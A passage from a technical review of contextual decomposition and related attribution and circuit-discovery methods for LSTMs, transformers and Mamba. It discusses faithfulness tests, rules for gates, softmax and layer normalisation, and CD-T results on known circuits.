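- *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested translations of sentences that give no clue to a person's gender. Llama 2 and TowerBase chose a masculine form about 85 per cent of the time. TowerInstruct, which had further training to follow instructions, chose feminine forms in about 25 per cent of cases.
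- *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) used images that left gender unclear. Four models classified hairdressers as male 88 to 97 per cent of the time, although 92 per cent of US hairdressers are women. When asked for an open description, however, most of the models wrote "the person".
- *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared eight models with surveys in four countries. Asked directly about the gender associated with a role, the models broadly matched local opinion. When gender came up only implicitly, six of the eight shifted significantly towards men.

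*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) finds no masculine default. Nearly all of the 22 models it covers overused "she" for stereotypically female jobs and "he" for stereotypically male ones. In completions about female jobs, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose "she" over 45 per cent of the time and "he" under 4 per cent. The Gulordava network, by contrast, favoured "he" even when both people in the sentence had stereotypically female jobs.

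*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found the opposite preference. Ten models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only 5. All ten models produced a lower proportion of men than either labour statistics or human stereotypes would predict.

Llama 2 uses masculine forms in translation but "she" for stereotypically female jobs. The tasks differ in how much they reveal about the person, and developers may have tuned some models to write about women more often. In models like these, the default depends on both the model and the task. The 2019 result covers one way of prompting a network trained only on Wikipedia, where a masculine default fits both the predictions and the word counts.

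## Do the scores reflect what the network computes?

CD guarantees only that the inside and outside parts add up to the logit. Analysts usually also assume that CD has divided the logit correctly between the phrase and its context, and they often assume that the score predicts what the network would do if the input changed.

The parts add up to the correct total by construction, but it is much harder to establish that the total is divided correctly, since nobody has an independent record of what each word contributed in a trained network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because conclusions about it can vary across tasks and models.

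*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. CD doesn't specify any interventions. If "boys" contributes 3 to the logit of "greet", the logit won't necessarily fall by 3 when someone deletes "boys", replaces its vector with zeros or writes "boy" instead.

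Pruned predictions don't test whether the scores reflect what the network computes. Pruning only discards part of the final hidden state after GCD has divided it, and the network never processes a different sentence. If the division is wrong, the pruned prediction is wrong too. Jumelet and colleagues infer "a strong causal relation between plural subjects and verbs" from these predictions, so their inference depends on GCD dividing the state correctly.

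### Adding and subtracting

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* tests CD on a task where the correct scores are known. An LSTM reads a sequence of number pairs, each containing one zero. In two randomly chosen pairs the nonzero number is in the first slot, and in all the others it is in the second. The network has to add the two nonzero numbers in the first slot, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest. If the two numbers are 0.9 and then 0.6, subtraction gives 0.3, and a correct explanation assigns 0.9 to the first number, −0.6 to the second and 0 to every other position.

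The researchers trained 50 networks for each task, each with a single hidden unit. The training sequences had 4 to 10 pairs and the 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14. All the networks solved their task almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The table gives the average correlation, in per cent, between each number and its score. For subtraction, the last column gives the share of all credit, ignoring signs, that went to the two relevant positions.

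| Method | Addition, first number | Addition, second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | Credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| CD | 99.997 | 99.997 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 99.995 | 99.995 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient times input | 99.960 | 99.954 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
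| Occlusion | 99.990 | 99.990 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |

CD is nearly perfect on addition but fails on subtraction, where the average correlation for the first number has the wrong sign. The standard deviation across the 50 networks is 39.1 points, so CD gave very different explanations for networks that all do the same job. It gave about half the credit to numbers that don't affect the answer.

The sizes of the scores are no better. The sum of the two numbers' scores had a mean squared error of 0.05 against the network's answer. The numbers in this task are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so the answers have a mean square of about 0.042, and giving both numbers a score of zero would have produced an error at least as small.

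A network can add numbers without tracking their order. To subtract, it has to track whether it has already seen a number, because the first number raises the answer and the second lowers it. The LSTM does this with its gates. The paper suggests that the weakness of contextual decomposition (CD) may come from saturated gates, whose values are so close to 0 or 1 that the sigmoid is nearly flat.

Suppose a gate gets 10 from the context and 2 from the phrase, with an intercept of 0. Its value is practically 1 with or without the phrase. CD still gives the phrase a share of 0.190, because in one of the two orders CD averages over, the phrase comes first and raises the gate from 0.5 to 0.881. That increase is calculated without the context, which was always present when the network processed the phrase in this sequence.

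CD's rule for products may be another cause. If a number's effect depends on what the network has already read, part of that effect comes from products of the number and its context. CD assigns those products to the outside part, but the answer to a subtraction depends on them.

A network with one hidden unit is very different from a language model with 1,300, and errors in single units might partly cancel in a larger network. The paper treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. Still, there are two reasons to take the failure seriously for language. Agreement depends on order, much as subtraction does. "The boy near the cars" and "The cars near the boy" contain the same words but need different verb forms. The gates are also saturated in the scheme that Lakretz and colleagues worked out for storing the subject's number.

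Success on subtraction does not guarantee correct explanations either. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested five attribution methods on four LSTMs whose weights the researcher had set by hand, so their strategies were known in advance. The networks classify strings from simple formal languages, some by counting and others by moving between a fixed set of states. All five methods produced wrong explanations, even though the networks made no mistakes.

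### How relevance propagation treats a gate

The version of layer-wise relevance propagation that succeeds on subtraction comes from Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. When credit passes backwards through a weighted sum $z_j$, each input $z_i$ gets a share in proportion to what it added:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

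Here $R_j$ is the credit that has reached the unit, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by nearly zero. Activation functions such as tanh pass credit back unchanged.

This formula doesn't cover products. For a product of a gate $z_g$ and a source $z_s$, the content that the gate scales, researchers have proposed several rules. They differ enormously even on addition:

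| Rule | Gate gets | Source gets | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source takes all | 0 | $R_j$ | 99.995 | 99.995 |
| Equal halves | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_j$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_j$ | 29.0 | 51.5 |
| Proportional to absolute values | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_j$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_j$ | 7.0 | 12.4 |
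| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R_j$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R_j$ | 0.8 | 10.1 |

Arras and colleagues proposed the first rule. It gives the gate no credit of its own, but the gate already affects the credit through the forward pass. Suppose a forget gate of 0.9 scales an old cell value of 0.5, and an input gate of 0.1 scales a candidate of 0.5. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, so the new cell value is 0.5. If credit of 2 reaches the cell, the formula for sums assigns 1.8 to the first product and 0.2 to the second. The old cell value and the candidate are equal, so the old cell gets nine times as much credit only because of the gates. Giving the gates a further share would count their effect twice.

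The proportional rule can also divide credit absurdly. For a gate of 0.9 and a source of −0.5, it assigns 225 per cent of the credit to the gate and −125 per cent to the source.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) mathematically justifies the rule that gives the source all the credit at a product and the gate none. It expresses this credit as a function of the gate and the source, then approximates the function with a Taylor expansion. In a standard LSTM, the expansion leads to this rule.

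GCD's IN set borrows from this rule, so GCD might do better than CD on subtraction, but Jumelet and colleagues report no arithmetic test of it. The borrowed rule alone doesn't guarantee success, because GCD and relevance propagation still differ in other ways. For example, when the candidate's intercept supplies the content, IN gives a phrase some credit for its effect on the input gate, while relevance propagation gives it none.

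Relevance propagation also treats activation functions differently from CD and GCD. For a tanh with inputs of 2 and −1, relevance propagation divides the output of 0.762 in proportion to the inputs, giving 1.523 and −0.762. CD and GCD give 1.244 and −0.482. If CD fails on subtraction because of saturation, GCD has at least part of the same problem.

### Deleting words from reviews

The second test in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* uses real text and a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. If a method has found the words that support the correct class, deleting them should quickly make the network misclassify the sentence. The researchers deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words. When the network had classified a sentence correctly, they began with the words that scored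 highest for the true class. When it had not, they began with the lowest-scoring words, whose removal should improve accuracy.

On the table's scale, 0 is the effect of deleting random words, and 100 is the effect of deleting words according to occlusion scores based on the class probability.

| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores first | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
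| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, logit | 96 | 50 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 97 | 49 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |

Occlusion is the standard for comparison here because it measures nearly the same thing as the test. CD comes close to it on correctly classified sentences. The five-point gap between CD and relevance propagation is small compared with the standard deviations, which reach 16 points. On misclassified sentences, the standard deviations are below 5 and CD is clearly behind.

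This is good evidence that CD finds words a sentiment classifier depends on. It is weaker evidence that the sizes of the scores are right, because the test uses only their ranking, and a method could rank words well while getting every size wrong. The test also covers only single words, not the phrases and interactions for which Murdoch and colleagues designed CD.

Sentiment can also often be predicted without word order. A logistic regression that ignores word order was only four points less accurate on film reviews than Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM. So CD's good result on sentiment doesn't show that it can explain a prediction that depends on which of two nouns came first.

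Poerner and colleagues raise a more general problem with deletion. It leaves broken sentences, so a change in the network's output can reflect the broken syntax as well as the missing word. Occlusion probably has a similar problem on subtraction, because every training sequence had two relevant numbers and the occluded sequence has only one.

### Scores that change with the surrounding words

CD's score is meant to measure the contribution of the phrase alone. Jin and colleagues therefore require that a phrase get the same score in any sentence. CD violates this requirement because the share of each activation it assigns to the phrase depends on the context. Singh and colleagues' version, ACD, applies activation functions to the phrase's part alone, but the way it divides the bias terms still depends on the context.

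Sampling and contextual decomposition averages a phrase's effect over many possible contexts instead of using the actual one. Suppose the phrase's input to a tanh is 2, and −1 and 2 are equally likely inputs from the context. Adding the phrase raises the output by 1.523 when the context's input is −1 and by 0.035 when it is 2. The phrase's share is the average, 0.779, whichever context the sentence contains. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues used a language model trained on the same texts to draw 20 samples of the ten words next to the phrase.

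They treat products in the same way, as the average change when the phrase's parts of both factors are present:

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta_1+\gamma_1)\odot(\beta_2+\gamma_2) - \gamma_1\odot\gamma_2\big]$$

When multiplied out, this expression includes the mixed products $\beta_1\odot\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_1\odot\beta_2$, which CD assigns to the contribution from outside the phrase. The method changes what counts as the phrase's contribution and also removes the dependence on one context.

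A second method, sampling and occlusion, also samples the context but then blanks out the phrase and measures how far the network's score falls. The table gives correlations for LSTMs on three datasets. Word scores are compared with the coefficients of a linear model, and phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings. TACRED is a dataset for recognising relations, such as being someone's sibling.

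| Method | Film reviews, words | Film reviews, phrases | Yelp, words | TACRED, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.745 | 0.651 |
| Sampling and CD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.779 | 0.682 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.768 | 0.735 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.694 | 0.576 |
| Phrase alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.791 | 0.577 |

Sampling improves CD in every column. For the last row, Jin and colleagues ran the network on the word or phrase by itself and used its output as the score. Surprisingly, this beat CD everywhere except on TACRED and nearly matched the sampling methods on phrases.

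Like the standards in the 2018 sentiment experiments, these ignore the rest of the sentence, so they favor scores that don't depend on context. There is also evidence about plausibility from people who ranked explanations of the TACRED network by how much they would trust the model. They ranked the combination of sampling and CD significantly above plain CD.

Independence from context makes sense for interaction scores, but less so for measuring the effect of "boys" in one particular sentence, where a nearby attractor may have changed that effect. Jin and colleagues accept that requiring this independence makes the explanation partly global, that is, partly about how the network treats a phrase in general.

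### Shapley values inside a network and across it

Activation shares are Shapley values, which have a reputation for dividing credit fairly. That reputation doesn't carry over to the scores for words. In a Shapley analysis of the whole network, the members of the group are the $n$ words in the set $N$, and the gain $v(S)$ is the logit when only the words in $S$ are present. Word $i$ then gets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

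CD divides the output of one function, feeds the shares into the next function as if they were ordinary inputs, and divides again. It never calculates $v(S)$, and with only two nested functions its result can already differ from the Shapley values for the whole expression. For $\tanh(\tanh(x_1 + x_2))$ with inputs of 2 and −1, the output is 0.642 and the Shapley values are 1.015 and −0.373, but dividing step by step gives 0.968 and −0.326. In the step-by-step calculation, the outer tanh receives 1.244 from $x_1$, although the inner tanh can never output a value above 1.

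Products cause larger differences. Suppose an intercept keeps an input gate practically shut, one word opens it to 1, and another word supplies a candidate of 1. The network writes 1 to the cell, and it would write nothing without either word. With the intercept first in every order, the methods divide the credit as follows:

| Method | Word that supplies the content | Word that opens the gate |
|---|---|---|
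| Shapley values of the whole | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CD | 0 | 0 |
| GCD with IN | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance propagation, source takes all | 1 | 0 |

CD and GCD calculate Shapley values for the sigmoid and the tanh in the same way. Their scores differ because they treat products differently, and the rule for products doesn't involve Shapley values. Jumelet and colleagues hope to improve GCD with a better approximation of Shapley values, but that wouldn't remove the difference, because the values for each function are already exact.

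A whole-network analysis can be cheap if it treats the phrase as one member and everything else as another. The phrase's Shapley value is then:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{phrase}) - v(\text{nothing})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{all}) - v(\text{rest})\big]$$

The first bracket is the network's output on the phrase alone minus its output on an empty text, and the second is occlusion. Computing both takes four runs of the network, and each bracket compares two outputs that the network actually produces.

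Methods that remove words from the input have to define what an absent word is. Zeros, padding symbols and deletions can all give the network inputs unlike anything in its training. Jumelet and Zuidema's experiment with brackets showed that this choice can matter a lot. CD avoids the choice because the network only processes the real sentence. But a small version of the same problem arises inside each gate, whenever CD evaluates a sigmoid with one of its inputs missing.

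### Agreement as a test of explanations

Subject-verb agreement can also serve to test explanation methods. Poerner and colleagues trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units to predict a verb's number from the words before it, copying Linzen and colleagues' design. They reasoned that if the network gets the number right, the subject should have the highest score of any word. If it gets the number wrong, the top word should at least be a noun with the number it predicted. They had about 1.4 million correct predictions and 20,000 wrong ones from Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method passed:

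| Method | Correct predictions, subject on top | Wrong predictions, noun with predicted number on top |
|---|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 86 | 57 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 86 | 52 |
| Occlusion | 86 | 46 |
| Integrated gradients | 78 | 46 |
| Gradient times input | 73 | 46 |
| Always the last word | 66 | 25 |
| Random word | 27 | 12 |

CD was not in the comparison, but its predecessor, Murdoch and Szlam's cell decomposition, was among the best methods. Poerner and colleagues still advise against cell decomposition in general, because it tracks only the information that the cell state adds up from step to step and misses what passes through the gates. CD does track the gates, so this criticism doesn't apply to it, but cell decomposition's good results may not carry over to it.

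The test assumes that the network relies on the subject. Poerner and colleagues point out that this may not hold for "few if any events in history are", where "few" is also a good sign of a plural verb. They conclude that the percentages are useful for comparing methods but not as absolute measures of accuracy.

That assumption is a bigger problem for GCD, whose main finding about agreement is that singular verbs get much of their support from words other than the subject. If that is true of the Gulordava network, a correct explanation would often fail the test, while a method that always picked the subject would pass. The assumption is safer for Poerner and colleagues' network, which was trained only to predict verb number.

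### When methods agree with one another

When there is no known answer to check against, agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that their scores are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) compared attribution scores for the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models with the measured effects of changing those features. The methods' scores correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects. In pairs of texts that differed in one known respect, the scores picked out an inserted sentiment signal well above chance (0.792, where 0.5 is chance) but reached only 0.520 for a deleted signal.

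Disagreement between methods may be more informative. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained the transformers BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over many sequences a neutral method should place its top score equally often at each position. They measured the distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 (even) to 1. For sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, while integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also most strongly favoured certain positions.

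Kamp and colleagues also checked two common measures of faithfulness: how much the prediction changes when only the top word remains, and when only that word is removed. Both were close to zero for every method, so neither revealed the gradient's bias. The models had learned nothing from these sequences, which makes this an unusually hard case for such measures, but the result is a reason to be cautious about tests like word deletion.

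None of the six methods was CD, and the models were transformers, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with GCD on an LSTM. It would be a useful control for a result from Kersten and colleagues' English LSTM, in which plural subjects favoured the plural verb far more often in the second half of a longer sentence than in Simple sentences. If GCD also gave certain positions higher scores in networks trained on random labels, part of that difference could come from the method.

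## Contextual decomposition in networks with attention

An LSTM has to carry everything it has read in a running state, whereas attention lets a network draw on each earlier position directly. At every position, the network calculates a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ by multiplying the position's current vector by three learned matrices. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at all available positions, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

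$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. An attention head is the unit that performs this calculation, and GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

An attention weight scales content much as an LSTM gate does, but it is harder to decompose. The query and the key each have an inside and an outside part, so their product has four terms:

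$$q_i \cdot k_j = \beta^q_i \cdot \beta^k_j + \beta^q_i \cdot \gamma^k_j + \gamma^q_i \cdot \beta^k_j + \gamma^q_i \cdot \gamma^k_j$$

Two of these terms mix the phrase with its context. The softmax then makes each weight depend on the scores of all positions, because raising one weight lowers the others.

Most networks with attention also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the layer's mean from every unit and divides the result by the layer's standard deviation. Each unit's output therefore depends on all the others.

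### Giving the remainder to the context

Kersten and colleagues needed rules for both operations to analyse their SHA-RNNs. For softmax and layer normalisation (LN), they apply the function to the inside part alone and assign whatever remains to the outside part:

$$\beta' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta) \qquad\qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{softmax}(\beta)$$

$$\beta' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta) - \delta \qquad\qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{LN}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{LN}(\beta) + \delta$$

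The constant $\delta$ is the intercept of the layer normalisation and is assigned to the outside. These rules keep all information about the context out of $\beta'$. Activation shares let some of it in, because some of the orders they average over put the context first.

A drawback of the strict separation is that a phrase that contributes nothing to the scores of two positions still gets an inside weight of 0.5 for each, because the softmax of two equal scores is 0.5 for both. The inside weights always add up to 1 and the outside weights to 0, whatever the phrase contributes. Suppose the phrase's part of the two scores is (2, 0) and the context's part is (−2, 1). The actual weight of the first position is 0.269, which the rule splits into 0.881 inside and −0.612 outside. Averaging over both orders would give the phrase 0.301 and the context −0.532, on top of the 0.5 that the position gets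 when all scores are zero.

The rule for layer normalisation causes a bigger problem. Multiplying the whole input of a layer normalisation by ten leaves its output practically unchanged, so applying it to the inside part alone erases that part's size. Take two units with values of 3 and −1, of which the phrase supplied only 0.1 and −0.1. With a gain of 1 and an intercept of 0, the normalised values are 1 and −1. Three possible rules divide the first unit's value very differently:

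| Rule | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the inside part alone | 1 | 0 |
| Average over both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtract each part's own mean, then divide by the actual standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Only the last rule preserves the proportion between the two parts. The rule of Kersten and colleagues attributes the entire value to the phrase, which contributed a thirtieth of it.

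This matters for their comparison of networks, in which the SHA-RNNs' subject scores favoured singular verbs more than the LSTMs' did. They attribute the difference to the architectures, but computing the SHA-RNN scores also involved rules that were not used for the LSTMs, so the method itself may account for some of the difference. They propose checking the results against other attribution methods, such as integrated gradients.

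### Rules for transformers

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, extended CD to transformers under the name CD-T. It inherits most of CD's rules. For activation functions it keeps the activation shares. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and intercept $b$, it uses Singh and colleagues' proportional division of the intercept:

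$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|} \odot b \qquad\qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|} \odot b$$

Queries, keys and values come from linear layers, so the same rule splits all three:

$$q_i = \beta^q_i + \gamma^q_i \qquad\quad k_j = \beta^k_j + \gamma^k_j \qquad\quad v_j = \beta^v_j + \gamma^v_j$$

In their 2024 preprint, Hsu and colleagues split only the values and leave the attention weights whole:

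$$\beta^y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\beta^v_j \qquad\qquad \gamma^y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\gamma^v_j$$

If a head gives "boys" a weight of 0.8, and one entry of that word's value is 0.9 inside and 0.1 outside, the word adds 0.72 to the inside part of the head's output and 0.08 to the outside part. Hsu and colleagues write that the weights could be split too, but that leaving them whole was easier to implement and gave reliable results. As with the forget gate under IN, the words that direct the head's attention to "boys" get no credit.

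Their 2025 conference version also carries the split from the queries and keys through to the head's output, so a word can get credit for its effect on the attention weights. Neither version gives a rule for layer normalisation, although the example above shows how much that choice can matter.

In the preprint, Hsu and colleagues still used CD-T to explain individual predictions by words and phrases, while the conference version focuses on a different use. When applied to two BERT classifiers in the preprint, CD-T found phrases whose sentiment or topic conflicted with the rest of the text. It also helped people identify the more accurate of two models.

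### From words to components

CD-T can put an internal component in focus instead of a phrase. If $a_x(s)$ is the output of head $s$ on text $x$, and $\mu(s)$ is its average output over a reference set of texts, the split at that head is:

$$\beta_s = a_x(s) - \mu(s) \qquad\qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s)$$

The inside part is what the head does differently on this text. CD-T follows it forward to any later component or to the logits.

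The purpose is to find a circuit, a small set of components that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when average activations replace the outputs of all the others. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Calculate each head's average output over the reference set, and make the model's output the target.
2. For every head before the target, split its output as above and carry the two parts forward to the target.
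3. Score each head by the size of the inside part that arrives there.
4. Add the heads with the highest scores to the circuit.
5. Remove any head whose absence improves the circuit's performance.
6. Make the newly selected heads the target and repeat from step 2, until the circuit performs about as well as the full model, stops improving, or has no earlier heads to add.

When the target is a set $T$ of internal components, the score of head $s$ is a ratio of sizes:

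$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of a vector's absolute values. One decomposition takes about as much computation as an ordinary run of the model, or less, since the program can store everything computed before the head being studied. Path patching, an older method that replaces a head's output and observes the effect, needs two runs per head. On a BERT model that graded prostate cancer from pathology reports, the preprint's method found a more faithful circuit than path patching and took half the time.

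Some settings are improvised. Heads in different layers produce scores of different magnitude, so Hsu and colleagues divide each score by its layer's average. They also found that the equations can become unstable when the inside and outside parts of an entry have opposite signs, so they set one part to zero and the other to the sum. For example, 5 inside and −4 outside could become 1 and 0. This preserves the total but discards the kind of cancellation that let the original CD represent a compliment and its reversal separately.

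### Tests on known circuits

Hsu and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks for which other researchers had worked out circuits by hand:

- In indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 Small has to continue "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- In Greater-than, the same model reads that something lasted from, say, 1732 to 17–, and should prefer endings above 32.
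- In Docstring, a small transformer with four attention layers has to name the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

"Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition" compares CD-T with ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP). ACDC removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the result too much. EAP estimates the effect of such changes from gradients. CD-T took seconds, about as long as EAP, while ACDC often took hours.

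The average ROC AUC of CD-T against the manual circuits was 97 per cent. This is the probability that a head from the manual circuit ranks above a head from outside it. Manual circuits are small, however. The one for Greater-than has 8 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, so even an AUC of 97 per cent there would mean that each of the 8 ranks, on average, below about four heads from outside the circuit.

The manual circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. For Docstring, CD-T selected nine distinct heads. Five are in the eight-head reference circuit, and three more are in an extended version that its creators had found to work better.

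A separate test compared the circuits with randomly chosen ones. CD-T's circuits were more faithful than at least 80 per cent of random circuits, even when the random ones were much larger:

| Task | Size of CD-T's circuit | Largest random circuits it still beat |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.4% | about 60% |
| Greater-than | 5.5% | about 60% |
| Docstring | 31.3% | about 80% |

Sizes are percentages of the full model. The IOI figure counts heads at particular word positions, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

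Faithfulness here has a narrower meaning than in the tests of word scores. It measures how much of the model's performance $m(M)$ the circuit $C$ recovers, starting from the performance $m(\emptyset)$ with all heads ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks, though the manual circuits did better than both at the same size. But a circuit with high faithfulness can still give many wrong answers. On Docstring, the task measure is the logit of the correct name minus the highest logit of any other name in the function. It averages 3.661 for the full model, 3.235 for CD-T's circuit and −2.095 with all heads ablated, which gives the circuit a faithfulness of 0.93. Yet the circuit chooses the correct name in only 57 per cent of the examples, while the full model does so in all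 of them.

Later work has found the same weakness in circuit evaluation generally. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks and found that the worse of two circuits sometimes scores higher on faithfulness, even when both have the same size and come from the same method. Overlap with a known circuit is no substitute for measuring faithfulness, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict faithfulness.

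### What happens when MLPs are included

Hsu and colleagues searched only among attention heads and left the rest of the model intact. Transformers also contain MLPs, layers that process each position separately, and these can take over much of the circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, reimplemented CD-T alongside other methods and let all of them choose among heads and MLPs for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small:

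| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Share of known heads found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 | 25 |
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.600 | 66 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 3,322 |

Both scores measure faithfulness. The patching score is measured after replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting text, and the ablation score after replacing it with zeros. ACDC scores low partly because the fixed circuit size doesn't suit it.

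CD-T did well on faithfulness but found none of the 15 known heads. Twelve of its 15 highest-ranked components were MLPs, and the other three were heads outside the known circuit. This result contrasts sharply with an AUC of 97 per cent. The difference in search space explains why most of the components were MLPs, but not why all three heads were outside the known circuit. The two implementations may also differ in detail. For newer models such as Llama, Seth and colleagues had to approximate some steps, including the products inside gated MLPs.

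### Sign and reference set

The score $R(s,T)$ does not reflect the direction of a head's effect, so a head that pushes towards "John" can score as high as one that pushes equally hard towards "Mary". Hsu and colleagues list this as a limitation but also see it as an advantage, because the IOI circuit contains heads that work against the right answer, and CD-T finds them where other methods struggle.

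In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) object to using an unsigned score to find heads that support a correct classification. Their version scores a head by what its inside part adds to the correct label's logit, minus the average it adds to the other labels' logits.

They also object to the reference set. CD-T doesn't need a contrasting partner for each text, and *Beyond Patching* counts contextual decomposition among the methods that avoid such contrasts. But the original experiments computed the averages $\mu(s)$ from specially altered texts. For IOI, random names replaced the repeated ones, so the inside part isolated what depends on the pattern of names. Ordinary text has no obvious equivalent to this alteration. Nur'aini and colleagues instead average over natural examples, with the same number from each class.

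They applied this version to sentiment classification in Indonesian with two Llama 3.2 models. For each circuit, they measured how much accuracy remained with only its heads active, and how much was lost when they ablated those heads:

| Model | Heads | Accuracy kept | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | CD-T circuit | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random heads outside it | 43.0% | 14.1% |
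| Llama 3.2 3B | CD-T circuit | 73.4% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random heads outside it | 37.9% | 4.3% |

The percentages are relative to the full model's accuracy. They are good evidence that the modified scores identify heads the models need for this task, because the test intervenes in the network. The effect was weaker in some related languages. In Buginese, ablating the 1B model's circuit reduced its accuracy by only 17.4 per cent.

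Nur'aini and colleagues then adapted the models to four regional languages by training only the circuit's heads and the layer normalisations, about 2.4 per cent of the parameters. The adapted models were competitive in the new languages with models trained in full, and their performance in Indonesian suffered less. Training heads outside the circuit sometimes worked as well for the new language, so the main benefit of training the circuit is that the model retains more of its performance in Indonesian.

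### Newer recurrent language models

Recurrent networks are again being used as an alternative to attention for long texts. Like CD, the methods described here for explaining these networks aim to divide an output among words, but none uses CD's rules. There seems to be no published decomposition of this kind for xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM.

Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, updates its state $H$ with an equation much like the LSTM's cell update:

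$$H_i = A_i \odot H_{i-1} + B_i \odot X_i$$

$A_i$ acts as a forget gate and $B_i$ as an input gate for the content $X_i$. Unlike LSTM gates, they don't depend on the layer's previous state. Given their values, the state is a sum with one term per position, as in Murdoch and Szlam's cell decomposition. The layer doesn't apply a tanh to this sum.

The obstacle comes earlier in the block, where Mamba mixes each position with a few preceding ones and applies the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, which isn't additive. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) applies SiLU to each word's part separately and adds the results. For parts of 2 and −1, this gives 1.762 − 0.269 = 1.493, but the true output is SiLU(1) = 0.731. CD's activation shares would be 1.381 and −0.650, which add up to the true output. *LaTIM*'s exact solution is to retrain the model without SiLU, and it reports no loss in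 task performance.

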